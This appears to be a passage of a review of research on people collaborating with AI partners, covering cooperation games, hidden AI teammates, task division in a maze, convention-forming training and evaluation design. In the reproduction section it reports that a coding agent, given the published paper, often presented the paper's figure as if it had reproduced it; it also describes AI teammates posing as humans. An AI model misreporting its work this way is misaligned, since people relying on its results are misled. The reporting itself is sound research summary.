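| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

One conversation before the game raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that little was left to renegotiate, because the model nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first.

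When people chatted with their partner before every round, they cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person (p = 0.051), and only 3 points more in the last three games. Everyone knew whether their partner was a person or an AI, so the label and the partner's behaviour changed together. Even the first move of a game doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because people had already chatted with their partner and, from the second game on, had already played with that kind of partner.

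People also had longer to chat with the AI (120 seconds) than with another person (40 seconds), partly because the model took time to reply. The groups that chatted with the AI played at one university, and the other two groups played at another. A change of university probably couldn't produce an effect as large as the 35 points from chat, but it might produce an 8-point difference.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that when people can talk, there is no evidence of a "machine penalty", meaning less cooperation with machines than with people. They didn't test human pairs without chat, so it's unclear whether talking removed a penalty or there was none to begin with.

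They also estimated which simple strategies best fitted people's choices. With chat before every round, tit-for-tat (cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move) fitted 40% of people playing with another person and none of those playing with the AI. Unconditional cooperation fitted 15% of people playing with another person and 40% of those playing with the AI, though this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.062).

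This is limited evidence that people are more forgiving towards an AI, because the two strategies look the same until someone defects. Only 16% of rounds with the AI came after a defection, compared with 29% with another person. When cooperation with the AI broke down, the person had defected first in 95% of cases, so most of the evidence about how people treated the AI comes from what they did after it retaliated. Someone who returns to cooperating at that point may be accepting a punishment they provoked. GPT-5.2 rarely defected unprovoked, so there is little evidence of how people would react if it did.

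People also wrote different things to the two kinds of partner. The next table covers only people's own messages when they could chat before every round. Everything a person wrote in one chat is counted together.

| What people wrote | To GPT-5.2 | To a person |
|---|---|---|
| A proposal to cooperate | 35% | 20% |
| Reasoning about points | 14% | 6% |
| Something about whether a player could be relied on | 12% | 2% |
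| A promise or commitment | 27% | 45% |
| Something social or emotional | 19% | 9% |

The paper's significance tests for partner type compare people who had a human partner with those who chatted with the AI only once per game, so they do not directly test the differences in this table. Chats between people were also very short, with a median of two words per person. Anwar and Georgalos point out that GPT-5.2 wrote long, strategic messages, and people may have replied in the same way. The share of social messages was no lower with the AI, unlike in the advertisement experiment, so people do not always talk less socially with an AI partner.

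The prisoner's dilemma requires trust as well as understanding, because a player can gain 7 points by defecting against a partner who cooperates, whereas partners in the matching games succeed or fail together. People might feel less guilty about exploiting a machine without finding it any harder to understand. The game also requires very little shared vocabulary, because there are only two actions and "let's both cooperate" is enough to describe a plan. Good results in this game therefore don't suggest that people and GPT-5.2 would easily agree on names for ten tangrams.

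### Teammates that people did not know were AI

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, kept the label the same and varied the AI's behaviour. They put 905 people into three-member teams with zero, one or two AI members. Nobody knew that a teammate might be an AI, and everyone appeared in the chat as Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

The teams ranked items for surviving a winter plane crash, discussed whom a self-driving car should protect, or developed a film plot. People did the task alone, discussed it with their team for 10 minutes, and then did it alone again. The researchers prompted each AI either to encourage others and look for agreement (supportive) or to question ideas and disagree (contrarian). Each AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting a message.

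The table shows the differences between teams of two people and one AI and all-human teams, in standard deviations. Psychological safety is how safe people felt speaking up or taking risks in the team. Two raters who did not know which teams included an AI scored the quality of the discussion. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| AI teammate | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
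|---|---|---|
| Supportive | +0.15 | +0.59* |
| Contrarian | −0.67* | −0.86* |

Since nobody knew about the AI in either kind of team, the difference between supportive and contrarian teammates must have started with what the AI wrote. The comparison with all-human teams is harder to interpret, because the researchers did not ask any people to be supportive or contrarian. A person told to keep disagreeing might have had the same effect.

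A worse discussion didn't always lead to worse answers. In the survival task, people who had worked with another person and a contrarian AI improved their rankings by about 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human teams. There was no such benefit in the other two tasks.

After the discussion, people classified 31% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human teammates as AI. Yan and colleagues report that their main results held after they adjusted for how well each person had told the two apart. They conclude that AI teammates can influence a team without anyone noticing them.

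However, that adjustment doesn't show whether believing a teammate was an AI made a difference, because the measure captures how accurately people identified their teammates, not what they believed about them. In a team with one AI and one other person, someone who thought both teammates were human would be right about one of them, and so would someone who thought both were AI, so both would score zero.

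*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined these judgements more closely in 786 people, using the same design. Again, people could not reliably tell AI teammates from human ones, although a computer program could do so very accurately from the chats. The recognition rates in the two studies are so similar that the papers may share some data, so they shouldn't count as independent findings.

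People tended to suspect that teammates who replied quickly or seemed scripted were AIs, but these suspicions were unreliable. Trust depended more on how the AI behaved than on whether a teammate was an AI. On a 7-point scale, people rated supportive AI teammates 0.7 points more trustworthy than contrarian ones, and human teammates 0.25 points more trustworthy than AI teammates overall.

### Whether belief explains the tangram result

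In the second tangram experiment by Jones and colleagues, people paired with the humanlike GPT-5 identified whether it was a person at about chance level, but their accuracy on the task was still far below that of human pairs. They should have done much better if people coordinate badly with an AI because they believe it's an AI.

People's beliefs about their partner could still matter a little, because 41% of these people thought they had an AI partner, compared with 16% of people with a human partner. But that gap is too small to explain the shortfall.

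Suppose these pairs were 20 points less accurate than human pairs, a little less than the gap at the end of the first experiment. For belief alone to explain this, thinking the partner was an AI would have to lower accuracy by 20 / 0.25 = 80 points. A human pair that finished at 93% would drop to 13%, close to the 10% expected from choosing among the ten figures at random.

Comparing the two prompts leads to the same conclusion. With the humanlike prompt, the share of people who thought GPT-5 was an AI fell by 47 percentage points, but accuracy improved only slightly. Even that improvement may have come from the shorter, more humanlike descriptions rather than from what people believed about their partner.

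People gave their answers only at the end, so some may have changed their minds during the game. Someone might have suspected an AI early on and made less effort, then later decided the partner was a person. A tangram experiment with all four combinations of label and partner could measure how much the label matters. The most useful group would be people who think their human partner is an AI. If they did nearly as well as ordinary human pairs, the label would explain very little of the shortfall.

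## When one partner should do most of the work

People in the advertisement experiment left much of the writing to the AI. An AI partner must also decide when to involve the person. One that rarely does so may be a poor collaborator, or it may be right, because asking someone who has nothing to add wastes time. Researchers can't tell which is true from the amount of work each partner does. They also need to know what each partner could do alone, and what the person could contribute at that point in the task.

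### A maze with two ways to the exit

In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a task that let them measure the first and control the second. A person and a language model each have a figure in a five-by-five maze, and the game ends when either figure reaches the exit. Only one figure can move per turn, and the pair has ten turns. The model gets a text description of the whole maze, while the person sees only the area around their own figure.

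On each turn, the model can move its own figure, give the person the turn and recommend a direction, or give the person the turn without a recommendation. The person can ignore the recommendation. Their advantage at the start is

Δ = *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>H</sub>

where *d*<sub>A</sub> is the number of steps from the model's figure to the exit and *d*<sub>H</sub> is the number from the person's.

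Suppose the model's figure is 7 steps away and the person's is 5, so Δ = 2. If the person takes every turn and goes the right way, the pair finishes in 5 turns, but if the model takes every turn, they need 7. Sharing the turns doesn't help, because only one figure has to arrive. If the model moves its own figure once, the person still has 5 steps to go, and the total rises to 6. If the distances are reversed, Δ = −2 and the model should take every turn. When both are 5 steps away, the model loses nothing by taking every turn.

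The prompt doesn't give the distances, so the model has to work them out. The table shows how often each model gave the person the first move, and how often it solved similar mazes alone.

| Model | Solved alone | Model nearer | Equal distance | Person nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
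| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Command R, a model from 2024, involved the person no more often when they were nearer than when the distances were equal, while the other three models involved the person mostly when it helped. Averages over the three starting positions could still make Command R look like the better collaborator, because it gave the person the first move 42.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol only 27.5%.

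Their mistakes often added few turns. When the person was nearer, pairs with Qwen needed 5.18 turns on average, the same as if they had wasted one step in each of seven of the 40 games. Command A+ gained much less from its partner. Its pairs averaged 6.78 turns, counting unfinished games as ten, although the model could have walked its own route in seven turns. Only 82% of the directions it chose in these games were right, compared with 97% for Qwen, so choosing the right partner wasn't enough to keep the games short.

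Whenever a model gave the person a first move, it also recommended a direction. In this task only the model could see the route, so a recommendation usually helped and had no downside. The recommendations therefore aren't evidence that models are reluctant to give up control.

All four human players were authors of the paper. This can't have affected the first-move figures, since the model chose before the player had done anything, but it may have affected the number of turns, because other people might follow good directions less reliably. All four played the same ten mazes, so the 40 games behind each percentage cover only ten different starting positions. The prompt called the partner a "teammate" without saying it was a person, so the experiment tests how models divide work with a partner, not how they treat people in particular.

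### When the person knows something the model doesn't

The model in the maze has all the information it needs to decide who should move. In ordinary work, the person may have information the model lacks, and the model first has to detect that it is missing information.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether models know when to ask a person for help, using programming and database tasks that contain missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. Models completed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information they needed, but only 4–24% when they had to judge when to ask. They rarely used the tool for asking questions at the right time. The tasks were designed so that models had to resolve every gap to pass, which makes the drop larger than it would be in work where a good guess is sometimes enough. Training a smaller model with rewards for asking good questions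 improved its judgement about when to ask.

Models may also ask about the wrong things. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), models had to make plans, such as assigning nurses, without knowing some facts that would change the best plan and others that wouldn't. Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. People didn't always volunteer what was needed either. After the model proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it.

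An agent that works alone in these tasks may look as confident as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the maze, but unlike Sol, it can't see what its partner can contribute.

### Counting how often partners use each other's work

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measure how much the two cooks' work in *Overcooked* depends on each other, which the score alone doesn't show. They describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before a player can do it, and its effects, which it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the earlier one creates a condition that the later one needs:

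effects of the first action ⊆ preconditions of the second

Putting an onion on a counter has the effect "onion on counter", which is a precondition for picking it up. If one cook puts the onion down and the other picks it up, that counts as one interdependence. The interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up contributing to the goal and the cooks aren't just passing it back and forth. This means that the cook who gave it away must not get it back in the same state, and the cook who received it must not have held it in that state before.

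Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students to play with four agents, all trained with varied partners. One cook can do the whole job in the Counter Circuit kitchen, but Forced Coordination requires both cooks. The table gives the average points and constructive interdependencies per game.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Counter Circuit: interdependencies | Forced Coordination: points | Forced Coordination: interdependencies |
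|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| Hidden preferences | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

Points and constructive interdependencies were strongly correlated in Forced Coordination (0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19). The correlation in Forced Coordination is strong partly because every soup there requires three onions and a dish to cross the counter. At 20 points per soup, the averages in the table come to almost exactly four interdependencies per soup, so in that layout the measure adds little information beyond the score.

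It is more useful in Counter Circuit. People and COLE served nearly four soups per game there, but one cook used something the other had passed only about once for every two soups. The agents there also failed to act on 70–98% of people's attempts to start an interdependence, compared with 37–41% in Forced Coordination. Some of these may not have been attempts to cooperate, since the count includes any onion a person placed on the counter, even just to free their hands.

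Ignoring a partner can be a mistake. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter saves a walk around it. When Biswas and colleagues paired the agents with a program that kept passing onions this way, COLE averaged 0.6 constructive interdependencies. It would have averaged 4.4 if it had followed the same plan. The fictitious co-play and hidden-preferences agents never used the onions, and their pairs scored nothing.

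But more interdependence doesn't always mean a better result. Two copies of COLE and two copies of the hidden-preferences agent both scored 120 points in Counter Circuit, although the COLE pair averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the other pair 1.8. Biswas and colleagues also trained agents with an extra reward for constructive interdependence. These agents relied on each other more but scored about the same. Researchers therefore need to measure both interdependence and score, because low interdependence is a problem only if the pair could have done better by working together.

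### Beating the person and beating the better partner

Let *H* be the person's score alone, *A* the AI's score alone and *C* their score together. Then

augmentation = *C* − *H*

synergy = *C* − max(*H*, *A*)

Augmentation is positive if the AI helps the person. Synergy is positive only if the combination also beats the AI alone, which is a harder test whenever the AI is better than the person. Both reviews by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found augmentation but not synergy on average. The experiments in the 2024 review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they provide little evidence about current models. The review still helps explain when combining a person and an AI is worthwhile.

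It discusses two tasks from an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

People judging hotel reviews would have done better by accepting everything the AI said, and much better still by choosing the right answer whenever they or the AI had it. If people's mistakes (45% of reviews) and the AI's (27%) were independent, at least one of the two would be right about 1 − 0.45 × 0.27 = 88% of the time. But people weren't good at recognising which answer was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

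The same pattern appeared across the review. Combinations of a person and an AI beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better alone, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short when the AI was better alone. In more than 95% of the combinations, though, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, so the review provides much more evidence about taking advice than about dividing work.

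The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27 standard deviations on tasks with a fixed set of answers. The combinations did better by 0.19 standard deviations on tasks where people created something, such as text or a picture, although this gain could be due to chance.

In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, teams of a person and an AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone, or 0.20 worse when the researchers left out unusual experiments. People gained more from the AI when it was the stronger partner. Augmentation (the team's gain over the person alone) and synergy (its gain over the better partner alone) were both higher in studies where the person and the AI did different parts of the task. This is only weak evidence for dividing the work, because those studies may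 have differed in other ways and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

### Why a fixed rule can't guarantee a gain

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining two partners' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the weaker partner, unless it nearly always follows the same partner. They assumed that each partner's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the questions a partner rates 90% likely to be yes, 90% really are.

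For example, a person and an AI might answer 150 yes-or-no questions by averaging their probabilities and saying yes if the average is above 50%.

| Person's probability | AI's probability | Questions | Really yes | Joint answer | Joint answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | Yes | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | No | 20 |

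Both partners are calibrated. The person gives a 90% chance of yes to 100 questions, of which 90 are yes, and a 40% chance to another 50, of which 20 are yes. Alone, the person would get 90 + 30 = 120 right, or 80%, and so would the AI. If they go with the more confident partner's answer, they get only 110 right, or 73%, because that partner is wrong whenever they disagree.

If they had noticed this and answered no whenever they disagreed, they would have got 130 right, or 87%. So synergy was possible, but only if the partners knew how their mistakes were related, which they could learn by finding out which answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the data from the 2024 review and found more synergy in experiments that gave people both feedback on outcomes and explanations from the AI. The experiments weren't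 designed to test this, so other differences between them could be responsible.

### Checking published research

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of sharing a skilled job. The study randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science article with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose two further checks of the findings.

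Some teams used no AI, others could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves. The experiment ran from February to November 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Result | People only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them, when successful | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
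| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

ChatGPT showed no sign of augmenting the teams' work. Teams that could use it did about as well as teams without it on most measures, but found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning those that could affect the article's claims. ChatGPT had little chance to improve the reproduction rate, because teams without it already succeeded 94% of the time. The organisers had chosen results they could reproduce themselves with only small changes. But teams without ChatGPT missed many of the known errors, so it had plenty of room to help with finding them.

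The experiment can't measure synergy, because no AI worked alone. People in the AI-led teams still wrote the prompts and ran code on their own computers when ChatGPT couldn't. They were also barred from using much of what they knew, so the 37% mostly shows what happens when the weaker partner has to lead. In focus groups, people from the AI-assisted teams said they gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and made the conceptual decisions themselves.

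Newer agents can do far more of this work alone. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two coding agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. The corresponding figures for Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1% and 35.8%. The whole-paper figures are more comparable to Brodeur and colleagues' measure, because their teams had to reproduce several results from an article. However, the two studies used different papers, and Alizadeh and colleagues had no human teams for comparison.

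AI can also check more papers than people reasonably could. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an automated check on 4,452 sets of data and code from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Someone still has to decide which of these matter, since a discrepancy in an appendix may not affect an article's main claim.

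Sometimes a person can help most by controlling what the agent sees. Ten of the tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues used were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code recognised this every time when it had only the replication files, but only 63% of the time when it also had the published paper. Otherwise, it tended to report the paper's number as if it had reproduced it. Yet having the paper slightly improved its accuracy across all the tasks, so always withholding it would lose some correct answers elsewhere.

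## How to build and test an AI partner for people

Most of the experiments so far measured how well people worked with an AI as it was. Developers can also change the AI. In cooperative video games, training agents with more varied partners made them easier for people to play with. Researchers have tried training language models to form conventions, showing them more of the person's work, giving them personalities and adding rules about who checks what.

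### Rewarding short messages that work

A director says "the ice skater" because it is quick to say and the matcher still understands it. Vaduguru and colleagues used both criteria to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model played the director in simulated matching games with four pictures. On each turn it wrote four descriptions of the target, and another model guessed the target from each one. Training then made the director more likely to write the shortest description that led to a correct guess, and less likely to write longer ones or ones that failed.

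Suppose the four descriptions turn out like this:

| Description | Words | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Right |
| B | 6 | Right |
| C | 3 | Wrong |
| D | 8 | Wrong |

B beats the other three. If only success counted, A and B would tie, ahead of C and D. If only length counted, C would win even though it doesn't work.

The procedure compares only descriptions written for the same turn, so it doesn't directly train the model to be briefer than last time. Once a matcher has seen which picture a long description refers to, a few words of it may be enough to identify the picture. The shortest description that works therefore gets shorter as the game goes on, and the model learns to shorten its descriptions.

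The researchers then had people play as matchers, with pictures the model had not seen in training. With photographs, the model's messages became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages also became shorter and success also rose. By the fourth repetition of a picture, people responded 52% faster with photographs and 35% faster with tangrams. Some of that speedup comes from getting to know the pictures, but on the last repetition people also responded faster to this model than to one rewarded only for success.

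The model rewarded only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew another 7% during the game. When Vaduguru and colleagues tested the model rewarded only for brevity with simulated matchers, the matchers' accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance.

Very short messages from an AI partner can be hard for people to understand. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people tried to pick the right flag out of ten from a GPT model's description. They succeeded 85% of the time with five words of ordinary language and 43% of the time with one word. A GPT model given the same task did better than people in both cases, so a developer who tested only AI pairs would have underestimated how often people fail. However, these people had no history with the model that wrote the descriptions, and a single word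 that fails at the start of a game may work well once both partners have agreed on it.

In Vaduguru and colleagues' games, the model always described and the person always matched, so the results don't show whether the model would understand a short name a person had invented. The human benchmark consists of only 12 tangram games directed by people, and in half of those the director kept changing the wording.

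### Learning from how people shorten names

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took their training examples from human conversation instead. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mention in full and later refer to more briefly. About 11,000 examples taught the model to use the shorter phrase for later mentions. Another 10,000 taught it to keep the full phrase for a first mention, when the listener couldn't yet know what the short one meant. The model also learned to write a special marker before anything it mentioned again.

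The researchers tested the resulting models with a word game. The director had to describe one of four everyday items without naming it, and each item came up six times. Gemma 2 9B shortened its descriptions from 42 characters to 31, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 48 to 42. Both became more accurate as their descriptions got shorter. The original models' descriptions didn't get shorter. People's descriptions ended up much shorter than the models', at 17 characters, but that figure excludes the 35.5% of people who kept changing their wording, some of whom had misread the instructions.

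Neither model had trained on this game, so the habit carried over from television dialogue. Their scores on a test of general ability also changed little, by +0.2 and −0.8 points. Vaduguru and colleagues' model, by contrast, trained on the same kind of game it was tested on.

But the matcher was GPT-4o-mini, so we don't know how well people would have followed the trained models. Learning from scripts also gives a model no reason to be brief. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this and leave for future work the case where a speaker notices that the listener is confused and returns to a longer description. In practice, a partner would often need to do that. A model trained on both kinds of example might learn when people shorten descriptions and whether the shorter ones worked, but neither team tried this.

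### Letting the AI see the shared canvas

In the puzzle experiment, GPT-4.1 couldn't see the board its partner was working on, a problem two people working at the same table rarely have. *An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an AI can follow the work on a shared digital canvas.

Twenty designers developed ideas for an electric scooter and for headphones, talking aloud to an AI as they drew and wrote. For one product, the AI received a screenshot of the canvas and a note on what the designer was doing every 60 to 90 seconds. For the other, it was told only which step of the task the designer had reached. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the replies, but a researcher sitting beside the designer watched the screen and wrote the notes, standing in for a system that didn't exist yet. The designers learned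 this only after the sessions.

After exclusions, 14 designers remained. When the AI could follow their work, they spoke to it more often (27 turns against 21) and more briefly (10 seconds a turn against 14), which Cheng and colleagues describe as more fluent communication. Multiplying the averages gives roughly four and a half minutes of talking with this AI and just under five with the other, so designers seem to have talked for about as long with each.

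Participants used pointing words such as "this" about equally often in both conditions. That might be expected, since in both they could select something on the canvas and refer to it that way.

In interviews, several designers said the unaware AI made suggestions about one requirement while they were working on another. The unaware AI also spoke up unprompted, so some of the difference may come from its irrelevant interruptions rather than from the other AI's awareness. An unaware AI that waited until someone asked might have done nearly as well as the aware one. The designers also knew when the AI could see them, because its camera view was on the screen, and what they believed about it may have changed how they talked to it. The researchers did not measure design quality.

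### Matching the AI's personality to the person

Ju and Aral's paper on personality pairing is a second analysis of the advertisement experiment. It covers only the mixed pairs, in which 1,258 people made advertisements with GPT-4o. The platform, the dates and the number of people in mixed pairs are the same.

Each AI received a prompt that made it high or low, at random, on each of five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The people answered ten questions about their own personalities. Ju and Aral then tested all 25 combinations of a human trait and an AI trait, and corrected for the number of tests.

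The three clearest effects of personality pairing on overall advertisement quality were all harmful, although the paper's title says that pairing improves collaboration. Advertisements were worse when extraverted people worked with a conscientious AI, when conscientious people worked with an agreeable one, and when people high in neuroticism worked with a conscientious one. Ju and Aral suggest that a compliant AI carries out a confident person's plan without questioning it.

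The chats offer little support for this. With conscientious people, the agreeable AI pushed back in 0.3% of its messages and the less agreeable one in 0.4%. In general, the prompts changed the AI's behaviour only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on the measures designed to detect each trait. Something the researchers didn't measure may have affected quality, or the results for some pairings may not replicate.

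On the positive side, advertisements by people high in neuroticism got more clicks if their AI was also high in neuroticism. But the two papers' findings differ on what makes people click. In this paper, advertisements with better pictures got more clicks, while in the main paper Ju and Aral found this for better text, even though the two papers share many of the same advertisements.

Every AI had a personality prompt, so the experiment can't show whether an AI with a well-matched personality works better than an ordinary assistant. For now, the case for making an AI question doubtful plans is stronger than the case for giving every user a personality test.

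### Shared memory and approval

Adding people to a team can make it worse if nobody knows who should check what. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) studied this in 1,482 sessions without human participants. One language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played both the AI and its two "human" colleagues, a data analyst and a researcher, who differed only in their instructions.

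The teams used tables of data to answer archaeology questions, such as which century copper first peaked in. Some worked in an ordinary shared workspace. Others first wrote down who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. A third group had approval rules that required a named member to agree before certain actions took effect. The last group wrote down the same information and also had approval rules, and decided for themselves who should approve what.

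The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. The AI scored 0.71 alone.

| Colleagues | Ordinary workspace | Shared memory | Approval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Both colleagues | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The AI did worse with two colleagues and no added structure than it did alone. In the copper task, the simulated analyst asked for broader evidence, but the AI didn't have to act on the request, and it settled on the 9th century BCE instead of the 35th. When the AI needed the analyst's approval, the check came before it wrote its answer.

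The improvement from 0.63 to 0.76 is the clearest result. The lead over the AI alone is much less certain, because each average has a standard error of about 0.05. The AI working alone also had no planning stage, which might have helped it even without teammates. The lone AI's answers were the best supported by the evidence it had gathered, scoring 0.28 compared with 0.23 for the three-member teams with both kinds of structure.

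Real people might not get the same benefit. Three-member teams with both kinds of structure sent 18 messages per task instead of six, which takes a simulated colleague no effort but would take up a person's time. A busy person might also approve things without reading them. Kotalwar and colleagues say their findings need testing with real users, and present simulation as a way to choose which ideas are worth the expense of those tests.

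### How humanlike should the partner be?

Researchers disagree about how far an AI partner should imitate people. Zeng and colleagues argue that an AI has to refer to things in ways its partner will understand, and understand the partner's expressions in return. People do this by proposing names, checking them and settling on the ones that work, so they should have to adjust less to an AI that does the same. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) reports that developers add humanlike features partly because they think users prefer systems that communicate like people.

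The best evidence for this side is that people understood Vaduguru and colleagues' model more quickly and accurately as it shortened its descriptions. The evidence for imitating surface features of human speech is weaker, since the humanlike prompt in the tangram game barely improved accuracy.

Ju and Aral lean towards the opposite view, that people do better when they recognise the AI and simply tell it what to do. Their best evidence is that human-AI pairs who kept more to the task made better-rated advertisements. But they had told the AI to pretend to be human, so the experiment did not test an openly artificial partner. The repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment did test one, and people who could chat with GPT-5.2 cooperated with it at least as often as people did with each other.

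An AI partner that people mistake for a human can cause problems even when the task goes well. People who think their partner is human will expect it to remember what they agreed and to speak up when it is lost. In the tangram game, most people took the humanlike GPT-5 for a person, although they did far worse with it than human pairs did. Jones and colleagues worry that people may not notice such failings. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), a study of people writing with a humanlike agent, warns that people may trust its suggestions when they shouldn't and lose track of whose text it is. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) adds that warm replies can comfort people but also lead them to expect a relationship the system can't offer.

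Much of the dispute disappears when imitating how people coordinate is separated from seeming to be a person. An AI can keep a name that worked, drop words its partner no longer needs and ask when it is unsure without seeming to be a person. In Vaduguru and colleagues' study, participants knew the model as "the blue robot", and the short names still worked. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) advises designers to avoid unnecessary language that implies a human identity, feelings or personal opinions. It doesn't treat every humanlike phrase as a danger, and cites an experiment in which a system that called itself "I" seemed no more human overall than one that called itself "the system".

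The remaining disagreement is about cases where humanlike manners might themselves help, for example by making people more willing to talk. This may depend on the users. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), whose authors include Google employees, found that the effects of humanlike design on engagement and trust differed around the world.

### A test with real people

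A developer who has trained a model to form conventions needs more than one task to test whether it is now a better partner. A matching game with ten tangrams shows whether partners build names together, but nobody can play it alone, so the test also needs ordinary work that one person could do, such as writing advertisements. The developer should assign people to partners at random and include the original model as well as the new one.

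| Part of the test | What it would detect |
|---|---|
| People with the new model and people with the original | Whether the training helped |
| Human pairs | How much is lost by replacing a person |
| Pairs of copies | Whether the model can do the task at all, and whether its habits suit only itself |
| A person alone and the model alone, on the work task | Whether the model helps the person, and whether the person adds anything |
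| Partners swap roles, with a separate score for each | Whether the trouble lies in describing or in understanding |
| Five rounds with the same figures | Whether the pair improves, or only starts well |
| Words, turns and time for each partner | Whether one partner is paying for the pair's success |
| Beliefs about the partner | Whether people are reacting to the model or to the idea of an AI |

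When the AI is tested with real people, partners should be able to talk freely, because a matcher who can't ask questions can't repair a bad description. The developer can use simulated people to find faults early, but they can't replace this test, because the human proxies in *Overcooked* predicted people's scores poorly.

After the fifth round, testers should give the model a new human partner and tell it about the change. If the model has learned to adapt, it will return to fuller descriptions, as people need to do with a stranger. If it has only learned to be brief, it will keep using names the new partner has never heard, and accuracy will drop. Testers could also add a game such as Hanabi to measure the convention gap, which would show whether people read more into the model's messages than their literal meaning.

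Success and effort are easier to compare between versions of a model if they are combined. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), which trains models to be both accurate and efficient, uses this measure during development:

d = √(a² + e²)

a = max(0, (A<sub>human</sub> − A) / (A<sub>human</sub> − A<sub>original</sub>))

e = max(0, (L − L<sub>human</sub>) / (L<sub>original</sub> − L<sub>human</sub>))

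Here A is accuracy and L is the length of the descriptions. Suppose human directors reach 90% accuracy with six words, the original model reaches 60% with 30 words, and the new one reaches 80% with 12. Then a = 10/30, e = 6/24 and d is about 0.42. The original model always scores 1.41, and a model that matches people on both accuracy and length scores zero. Descriptions shorter than people's don't improve the score, so a model can't offset lower accuracy with brevity. Researchers should still publish the separate figures, because very different partners can have the same d.

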